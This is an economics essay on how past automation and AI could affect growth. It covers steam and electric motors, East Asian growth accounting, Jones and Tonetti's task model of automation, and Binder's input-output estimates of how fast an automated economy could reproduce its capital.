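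Even very fast capital accumulation adds little to growth while a sector is small. Railway capital per worker, for example, grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850 but added only 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. These figures exclude spillover benefits to other firms, such as being able to build factories in new locations. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps larger afterwards, which would mean that steam's impact came even later.

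Coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, and almost 80% in 1800, according to figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce from the historian Tony Wrigley. The country had only about 35,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1800, so people must have burned most of that coal for heat. Getting the same energy from wood would have taken 18 times as much firewood as the country used in 1750. So the move away from land probably began with coal in hearths and furnaces, and steam engines extended it to mechanical power several decades later.

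Total output also accelerated gradually. On Crafts's figures, British GDP grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, by 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and by 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. The annual growth rate quadrupled, but this took most of a century, and the final rate was far below the 30% that would count as explosive today. This resembles the gradual transition in Hansen and Prescott's model more than a sudden change caused by a single machine.

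### Factories rebuilt around electric motors

Steam power was slow to have much effect partly because the early engines were poor. Electric motors worked well decades before they had much effect on productivity, so something else must have caused that delay.

In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to individual machines. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Group drive, a later arrangement, used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that saving energy mattered less than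 getting more output from the same capital and labour.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how unit drive let firms design factories differently. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so firms could arrange them in the order materials passed through the plant. Buildings no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Firms could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

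Few of these gains were available in an old building. The economic historian Paul David argued in a 1990 passage, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that the delay occurred because replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was unprofitable. Suppose a steam factory costs $80,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $60,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year to pay for its construction. If a new steam factory would cost as much to build as an electric one, a firm that needs a new factory will choose electric. But a firm that already has a steam factory saves $10,000 a year by keeping it.

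Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its real price to American users fell substantially between about 1914 and 1917, as regional power companies replaced small generators in individual plants. The share of factory power supplied by electric motors then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, while firms were building many new plants.

From 1919 to 1929, TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions that happened to coincide. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose more slowly, by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, because manufacturing was only one part of it.

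The surge came from firms replacing old capital with a different kind, as in the vintage models, rather than from accumulating more capital relative to output. The ratio of capital to output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

Electrification may not explain all of the productivity gains. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages relative to other prices rose to between 50 and 70% above their level a decade earlier. Expensive labour gives firms a reason to mechanise, as in Zeira's model. It also led them to hire more carefully and keep workers for longer. David and Wright argue that the changes in technology and in the labour market reinforced each other, and reject a purely technological explanation. Industries that electrified faster had larger gains in output per unit of capital,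 which is evidence that electric motors contributed, but wages were rising in all of these industries at the same time.

Crafts estimates that steam gave its main boost to growth about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computing and telecommunications had an effect sooner, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990 and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001, compared with 0.38 for steam at its peak. Part of the difference comes from price indices that fully count improvements in computers. Correcting for that would lower computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points, leaving it well ahead of steam's.

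Three technologies are too few to show that delays are getting shorter, and the reasons for the delays probably matter more than their length. AI that could do office work through existing computers would not need new buildings, so the 1920s may be a poor guide to how fast it spreads. Robots are more like electric motors, because most factories and warehouses are laid out for people, and owners will often find it cheaper to keep using the buildings they have than to rebuild.

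### East Asia and the limits of accumulation

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew much faster than Britain or the United States ever had. From the mid-1960s to about 1990, output rose by roughly 7 to 10% a year in each of them. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1995) found that most of this growth came from using more inputs. People moved from farms to factories, more women took jobs, education improved and investment was very high. In Singapore, the share of the population at work rose from 27% to 51%.

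TFP growth outside farming ranged from 0.2% a year in Singapore to 2.3% in Hong Kong, which is ordinary by international standards. On Young's account, Singapore's growth of more than 8% a year owed almost nothing to greater efficiency, and it would have to slow because Singapore could not double the share of its people at work a second time.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked these results against wages and returns to capital. All income goes to the owners of some input, so output equals rK + wL, where r is the return on a unit of capital and w is the wage. Turning this into growth rates gives:

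growth of Y − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L = s_K × growth of r + s_L × growth of w

s_K and s_L are capital's and labour's shares of income. The left side is TFP growth as Young measured it. The right side, called the dual measure, uses only prices, so an economy with rising productivity must be paying more for labour, capital or both. With perfect data, the two sides would be equal.

The two methods gave similar results for South Korea and Hong Kong. The dual measure was higher by about 1 percentage point a year for Taiwan and by more than 2 points for Singapore. According to Singapore's national accounts, capital grew almost 3 percentage points a year faster than output. With a constant capital share, the return to capital should have halved in about 25 years. Hsieh found that it hardly changed, which suggests that the national accounts overstated investment and that productivity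 did grow.

The dual measure can also go wrong. Gregory Clark's estimates, which use it, imply that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity rose 95% between 1500 and 1850. They attribute the disagreement largely to differences in the factor prices used and the weights given to them. Hsieh's result likewise depends on whether the interest rates and other returns available for Singapore reflect what an extra unit of capital added to output.

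The dispute affects the ranking of the four economies more than the estimated role of accumulation. Even if Hsieh is right about Singapore, TFP growth of a little over 2% a year would explain only about a quarter of its official output growth. Increases in capital and labour accounted for most of the growth in all four economies.

Growth of about 10% a year for a generation is sometimes taken as a rough ceiling for any economy. That may be too high for countries at the technological frontier, because the East Asian countries that grew this fast, including China later, could copy what richer countries had already paid to develop. They could also sell to a world market much larger than their own.

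It may also be too low for an economy with AI. The four economies still needed people to operate their machines, and they were adding capital much faster than workers. If capital grows by 12% a year and has a weight of 0.35, it adds 4.2 percentage points to growth. If machines could do all the work, capital's weight would be close to 1 and the same accumulation would add almost 12 points.

Even that is well short of 30%. An AK economy that invests 40% of its output, a very high rate even by East Asian standards, and loses 5% of its capital a year would grow 30% a year only if each unit of capital produced 0.875 units of output annually. The American figure is about 0.29. Full automation and East Asian investment rates would therefore not produce explosive growth unless machines also became about three times as productive for their cost.

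### Land then, labour now

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares land in industrialising Britain with labour today. From 1600 to 1800, towns and early industry grew, but the need for land held them back until coal and steam could substitute for it. Since about 1970, software and other information industries have grown in economies that still depend on people. If AI could replace people as coal replaced pasture and woodland, growth might similarly accelerate. The essay contrasts this kind of substitution with the adoption of farming, which also raised productivity greatly but left production dependent on land.

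The British evidence supports the main part of this argument. A fixed input with a large weight makes other inputs less useful, and reducing its weight raises growth even when productivity improves no faster. The change could also be larger with AI. In Britain, the combined exponent on capital and labour rose from 0.46 to 0.71. If machines replaced labour throughout the economy, capital's exponent could rise from about 0.35 to about 0.95.

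Machines that could do people's work could also multiply faster than people did, because they would not need years to mature and their number could rise as fast as investment allowed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and that England would have needed more than a century to recover half of the population lost in a plague. These estimates give only weak support to the idea that higher output quickly produced more people and more ideas.

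But a weaker constraint allows higher output without determining how soon it arrives. In a version of the English model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land had its pre-industrial weight, and 18-fold if it had its 1860 weight. In the model, the actual wage in 1860 was less than a fifth of the level towards which it was heading. *Explosive growth from substitution* accepts a similar point about AI, and predicts that the effect on growth will be gradual because other kinds of capital take time to build.

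Replacing labour may also be harder than replacing land. Much of what land provided was energy, and coal was a cheap substitute that people already knew how to use. Labour does thousands of different things, as the essay acknowledges, and demand may shift towards tasks that machines do badly, such as health care. Growth rose even though coal only partly replaced land, which still had a weight of 0.29 in 1860. But growth did not become explosive, and for that to happen AI would probably have to reduce the need for labour much more than coal reduced the need for land.

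If such a change is under way, labour's share of income should fall. *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that it had not declined much so far in the 2020s. The tests based on Nordhaus's work, now extended to 2025, also show little sign of the change. These figures show nothing like the change in Britain, where land's weight fell by almost half in a century.

A stable labour share is better evidence about the present than about the future. In the English estimates, land's weight fell while growth was rising, with no sign that it fell first. Labour's share can also stay high while machines take over most tasks, as in the earlier model where people keep a few essential tasks. In that case, the share would begin to fall only when automation outpaced capital accumulation, and growth would already be rising by then.

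## Growth accounting: how much past automation contributed

The labour share can remain stable even when a great deal of automation takes place. Standard growth accounts can also obscure automation's contribution, because TFP combines the gains from automation with every other kind of improvement. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure that contribution directly. Their paper is a working draft whose numbers have changed several times. The figures here come from the 29 March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

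### Tasks as complements

In their model, the economy performs a fixed range of tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines used + worker productivity × workers used

Firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, however, σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements.

An economy with two equally weighted tasks and σ at 0.5 shows how this limits growth. Its output is:

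Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If both start at 1, output is 1. If the first task becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If it becomes infinitely productive, output rises only to 2, because the second task is now the weak link. The earlier limit of 4 for an economy with half its tasks automated was higher because displaced workers moved to the other half.

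Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to whole categories of work. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). They put software at about 2% of GDP and assume cognitive labour accounts for a third. The table gives the resulting rise in GDP for each.

| σ | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive labour |
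|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain from cognitive labour is about 19% if nothing else changes, which means the displaced cognitive workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that a later article by Jones also arrives at 19%, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

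Jones and Tonetti base their evidence for σ on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, including a review that puts the average elasticity at 0.3. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all of these are upper limits on σ, because they also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

Spending on computers also supports a low elasticity of substitution. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet information technology's share of private business income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. Computers also took over new tasks during those years, which should have raised their share further, so the fall is fairly strong evidence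 of weak links.

### Separating better machines from better workers

The model divides TFP growth as follows:

TFP growth = z + h + s_K × (m − h)

Here m is the yearly growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they do, h is the same for workers, z is growth from all other sources, and s_K is the capital share. The gap between machines' and workers' productivity growth, m − h, adds to TFP growth only in proportion to the capital share.

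No term in this equation represents the act of automating a task. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing at that moment and gains only later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Google added very little in its first year, so the contribution credited to its entry depends on how many later years are counted.

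Official statistics provide TFP growth and the capital share but not m or h. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti calculate labour-augmenting productivity, A, from output per unit of labour and labour's share of income. In the model it grows at:

growth of A = z + h + x / (1 − σ)

The automation rate, x, is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Automation raises A because workers can then concentrate on fewer tasks.

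This equation is exact if newly automated tasks use an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti assume they use at least that much, so the equation gives limits rather than exact values. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations, so calculation takes people a lot of time, and it was automated early.

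In American private business from 1950 to 2023, A grew by 2.3% a year and x averaged 1.7%. With σ at 0.3, the automation term is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year, so z and h together contributed at most −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, at least 1.3 points more than that contribution, and the capital share averaged 0.35. The machines' lead was therefore at least 1.3/0.35, or about 3.7 points a year (3.6 using unrounded figures).

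TFP already excludes the effect of better education, which helps explain why workers improved so little by this measure. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

The accounts also help explain why capital-augmenting productivity, which measures how much effective capital each unit of capital provides, fell by 1.0% a year in private business even though machines improved. In the model, automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks, so each task gets less of it. The decline appears in the data before anyone estimates x, although inefficient use of capital could also contribute to it.

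### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti measure how much growth depended on automation by calculating what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines and workers still improve at their actual rates, but firms can use the better machines only for tasks that machines already did in 1950.

At first, improvements in those machines would have raised output nearly as much as they actually did. But as the tasks became cheaper, their share of income would have fallen, and further improvements would have added less. By 2023 the capital share would have been close to zero instead of 42%. Averaged over the period, TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

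More automation without better machines would not have produced the growth either. If machines had improved only as fast as workers, m − h would have been zero and would have contributed nothing to TFP, however many tasks machines did. Firms would also have had less reason to automate.

The table gives the estimates for private business and five industries. Growth and automation rates are yearly averages, and the last two columns are lower limits.

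| Sector | Automation frozen from | TFP growth | Automation rate | Machines' lead over workers | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
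| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The losses are smaller in most industries partly because they have accumulated only since 1987. Agriculture loses little despite starting in 1950, because its capital share is high and takes longer to shrink.

These figures cover only TFP, so they exclude growth from having more capital. Machines play a much larger role in them than in the accounts in the first section, but mainly because machines improved and spread to new tasks, and much less because there were more of them. The figures are not predictions of what would have happened in a real economy without further automation. Inventors who could not automate another task would probably have put more effort into helping people work better, which would have raised h.

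### How reliable is the measurement?

The automation rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has kept records of the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 tasks that were essential throughout the period, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. In private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

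Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in their January draft they called it the key "weak link" in their results. The published instructions for motor vehicles still refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, a phrase evidently left over from agriculture. The estimate also depends on how finely the list divides the work, because every task has equal weight.

The results for private business are very sensitive to this number and to σ:

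| Assumption | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 points | A few per cent at most |

A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti's slides from early January give the 134% figure because they use a σ of 0.5. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's February summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

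Halving the automation rate would lower the share of tasks that machines did in 2023 only from 81% to 64%. A list compiled by a language model could plausibly be wrong by that much. The lower limit on machines' lead would then almost disappear. The true lead could still be large, but the method could no longer be used to show it.

The accounts give good reason to think that automation and better machines have worked together, but the 87% figure is much less certain. Independent historians could improve it by checking the task lists against industry records, and could also test whether newly automated tasks used more labour than average.

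### An early estimate of AI's effect over ten years

A simpler method is to add up what AI might save, without using the past rate of automation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect over the next decade by multiplying the share of tasks it would affect by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of output and cut their cost by 15%, TFP would rise by 0.75% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu estimated AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

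This estimate uses a task share based on what AI systems could do in 2023. If later systems can do four times as many tasks at the same saving, the result is four times as large. In the same year as Acemoglu's estimate, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. Over a decade that amounts to about 7%, which could come from a 35% saving on a fifth of all tasks.

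Even the higher estimate is far from a takeoff, but the method could hardly have produced a takeoff because it counts only one round of savings on existing tasks. It leaves out the possibility that higher output funds more research, which then automates more tasks.

### Projections with feedback

Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in the second half of their paper. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines much more than it improves workers, and better machines take over tasks in both production and research. In one of the model's two main scenarios, machines' lead over workers keeps growing at its rate in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

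| | Private business rate | Computer industry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above its initial trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

They regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them. The faster scenario begins with growth at about twice its historical rate, so its starting point already differs noticeably from today's economy.

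Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, the economy becomes an AK economy in which A keeps rising, and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which workers improve. At the private business rate, the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years.

In a third case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth explodes then depends on a measure of feedback, Φ, which is approximately:

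Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1. The exact value in the private business scenario is 0.95, just below the threshold for a finite-time singularity, so growth approaches a constant 19% a year, but very slowly. In the computer scenario, Φ is 2.06 and growth explodes.

The private business result is too close to the threshold to be reliable. In the January slides, which used a σ of 0.5, Φ was 1.40 and growth did explode. If the automation rate were half the estimate, Φ would be only about 0.6. Whether history suggests an eventual explosion therefore depends on inputs that the evidence leaves uncertain.

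The slow start is a more robust result, at least while automation continues at its past rate. The slides use the same formula as for the ideas loop, and even with Φ at 1.40, the singularity is 178 years away.

In May, Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) raised the projected growth rate reached in the fast scenario from nearly 10% to 13% and left the slow scenario almost unchanged. The new figure is still less than half the 30% that counts as explosive growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the newer draft, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives the draft's σ as 0.2.

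### Which tasks will resist automation?

To project automation forward, Jones and Tonetti need to know how good machines could become at tasks that people still do. They rank all tasks by machines' advantage over people, choose a curve to describe that advantage, and fit it to the capital share and the automated share at four dates between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that history covers 81% of the curve. They extrapolate the other 19% and set its end by hand to produce the three cases.

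They say some work will probably need people for several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. According to Conversable Economist, he also notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2%.

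As Besiroglu argued in the debate with Clancy, earlier machines are a poor guide to AI that could take over many kinds of work at once. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems departed from the pattern of earlier automation about a decade ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at all the listed tasks that economic growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will grow by at least 30% a year.

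This forecast requires automation to speed up abruptly. At the past rate of 1.7% a year, automating 90% of the remaining tasks would take about 135 years, and at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% it would take 55. Doing it in ten years would require automating about 23% of the remaining tasks every year, more than five times the computer industry's rate. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete in tests. Those tests mostly cover cognitive work, and the claim that physical work will follow the same trend is largely an assumption.

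But a continuation of the past rate is also an assumption. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps' forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor thinks σ will stop mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. This is only partly right, since σ would still determine how far a shortage of energy or materials held back output. But machines can build power stations and mines, so growth would then be limited by how quickly machines could expand the supply of everything they need, rather than by how slowly people improve.

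## Input-output calculations: how fast an automated economy could reproduce its capital

How quickly machines could expand that supply depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Governments already collect much of the data needed to calculate this. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry uses. From these, economists can calculate an economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which its capital can grow if it reinvests all its net output. This is also called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it.

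In an AK economy, which has only one kind of capital, capital can reproduce itself at a rate equal to output per unit of capital minus depreciation. A real economy needs thousands of goods in the right proportions, and a shortage of one can limit production of the others.

### Machines and steel

Suppose an automated economy has 300 machines and makes only machines and steel. In a year, a machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a workshop makes one new machine out of 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

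The best arrangement puts 200 machines in workshops and 100 in mills. The mills make 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly what the workshops need for 200 new machines. After replacing the 30 that wear out, the economy has gained 170, or 57%. If new machines start work immediately, this is a continuous growth rate of 0.57 a year, which doubles the stock in 1.2 years. (The growth rates below are continuous too.)

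The economy grows more slowly with any other arrangement. With 250 machines in workshops and 50 in mills, steel runs short and the economy builds only 100 new machines. With 100 in workshops and 200 in mills, it again builds 100, and most of the steel is left over. Growth is 23% in both cases.

Counting machine time gives the same result. A new machine takes one machine-year in the workshop, plus half a machine-year to make its steel. The total is 1.5 machine-years, so each existing machine can make two-thirds of a new one a year. Subtracting the tenth of a machine that wears out each year leaves 0.57.

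If all the machines ran twice as many hours and wore out no faster, growth would more than double, to 1.23. If poorer ore halved the mills' output, a new machine would take 2 machine-years to make and growth would fall to 0.40. Growth would fall by less than a third because the workshops would need no more time than before.

### The calculation with many goods

With more goods, the calculation uses tables of numbers instead of single numbers:

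x = Mx + gCx + Dx

Here x lists the yearly output of every good. M gives the materials that go into one unit of each good, C the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and D how much of that capital wears out in a year. All output therefore goes to materials, new capital and replacements, leaving nothing for people to consume. The unknowns are the growth rate g and the mix of goods x.

Writing I for the table that leaves every quantity unchanged, the equation becomes:

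(I − M − D)⁻¹Cx = (1/g)x

This is an eigenvalue problem. Each solution is a mix of goods that the table on the left scales without changing its proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If all the industries depend on one another, directly or indirectly, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one such mix contains a positive amount of every good, and that this mix has the largest eigenvalue. The self-reproduction rate is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. For machines and steel the eigenvalue is 1.76, so the rate is again 0.57.

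### The American economy in 398 sectors

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made this calculation for the United States in a series of online essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). He started from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which he reduced to 398 sectors. Part 1 assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

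The statistics on capital are coarser than those on purchases. They cover only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors gets the average capital needs of its wider industry. Binder divides this capital into about 60 types of asset. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4%. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.

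Robots and computers then replace the workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. Replacing any worker, whether or not the job is physical, also takes computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. The server could match 30 brains, on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. That is about $14,000 per brain, close to the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for an AI worker. But the server runs around the clock and people work only about 2,000 hours a year, so Binder counts it as 130 workers, at about $3,300 each.

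The table gives the self-reproduction rate after each successive adjustment. The first column uses plants' actual operating hours in 2017. Emergency operation means running around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column assumes no stops, even for maintenance.

| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Emergency | All week, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
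| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With building delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. With delays included, it would double in 1.2 years under emergency operation and 9 months with no stops. If people consumed part of the output, on one standard assumption about how much they would save, those times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

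These rates are far above the 2.1% a year that an AK economy would achieve at the American ratio of 0.29 units of output per unit of capital. Two assumptions explain most of the difference. The first is the saving rate: the AK economy saves a quarter of its output, and reinvesting all of it would raise growth to 24%. The second is the amount of capital. Binder's total is $34 trillion, about half of the $70 trillion behind the 0.29 ratio, because he counts mainly what businesses use. Also using Binder's total, with the same output, would raise growth to about 54%, most of the way to the first figure in the table.

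The remaining difference depends partly on what the economy makes. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Switching to this mix would take several years, according to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using data with only 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose statistics he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The American rate on the same data is 0.54. The result therefore doesn't depend on some peculiarity of American industry, although all these countries use broadly similar methods.

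Like the example with machines and steel, Binder's calculation assumes that machines wear out with age, however much they are used. This assumption is also uncertain, but it makes little difference. If wear depended on use instead, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the rate with no stops about 9 points lower.

A larger question is whether industries could keep using inputs in the same proportions while the mix of output changed so much. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting five years ahead for an economy run by people, while Binder's calculation makes machinery's share of output 16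 times as large.

The figures also measure physical output, not GDP. Binder doesn't convert between them because full automation would change prices too much for the result to be meaningful. A rate of 0.32 is equivalent to 38% a year, which is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but that threshold refers to the monetary value of world output. If the prices of machines and metal collapsed, a rapid expansion in their output might raise GDP much less.

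### Waiting for new capital

Delays matter more when growth is fast. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, but every unit takes τ years to build and install. The capital that comes into use today is then the work of the smaller economy that existed τ years ago. If the economy grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so:

g = a·e^(−gτ)

With a delay of half a year, a = 1 gives a growth rate of about 0.70. Doubling a to 2 raises growth only to 1.13, and doubling it again to 4 raises growth to 1.71. A growth rate of 2 would require a = 5.4. Better machines therefore bring diminishing gains unless building also gets faster.

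In Part 1, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average wait is about half the building time because much of the material goes in near the end, so six months is right for a factory built in a year.

Much longer delays would slow growth but not stop it. With delays of half a year for equipment and two years for structures, the emergency rate before any allowance for mining would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and output would still double in about a year and a half. An average delay of two years for structures is pessimistic, since it implies that construction projects last about four years.

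### Cheaper buildings and older methods

Firms chose their 2017 production methods when labour was expensive and workers needed workspace. In Part 3 of the series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if it used other methods that exist now or existed in the past. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for these methods.

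He is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll services. That alone brings the emergency rate to 0.88, assuming builders match the fastest construction times achieved so far and permits take no time. He is less confident about three further changes. AI could bring average factories closer to the best ones. Firms could build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would still be running when output was a billion times larger. They could also replace some specialised machinery with robots, since a robot would cost about 8% of the wage it replaced. With all four changes, the rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41.

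The upper figure depends on the minimum weight assumed for each kind of equipment. These minimums are guesses by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them.

Binder also calculated the self-reproduction rate for the American economy in earlier years. With free labour, the rate has more than halved since 1947, even though American industry has become far more productive. Industry raised output per worker largely by using more capital to save labour, which also increased the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. When labour is free, saving it has no benefit, so only the greater need for capital affects the rate.

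Suppose the workshops in the machines-and-steel example replace workers by using two machines where they used to need one. Output per worker may rise a great deal, but making a new machine now takes 2.5 machine-years instead of 1.5, and the self-reproduction rate falls from 0.57 to 0.30.

An automated economy might therefore do better with some old methods. Binder found 97 sectors whose products are similar enough to compare over time, and used a computer to select the best method for each from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For heavy industry, the best methods were mostly the oldest. Combined with most of the other changes, this raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

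The long decline is more convincing than these exact figures. Factories today make different products from those of 1947, and for many goods Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales instead of tonnes. He also had no breakdown of capital by type for 1947, so he used the one for 1963.

### How soon a robot could pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note they describe as rough. They estimate how quickly the number of robots could double once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies.

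One method divides the value that American manufacturing added in 2022 by the value of its physical capital. The result is just under a half, which suggests that the capital could double in about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They also think that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

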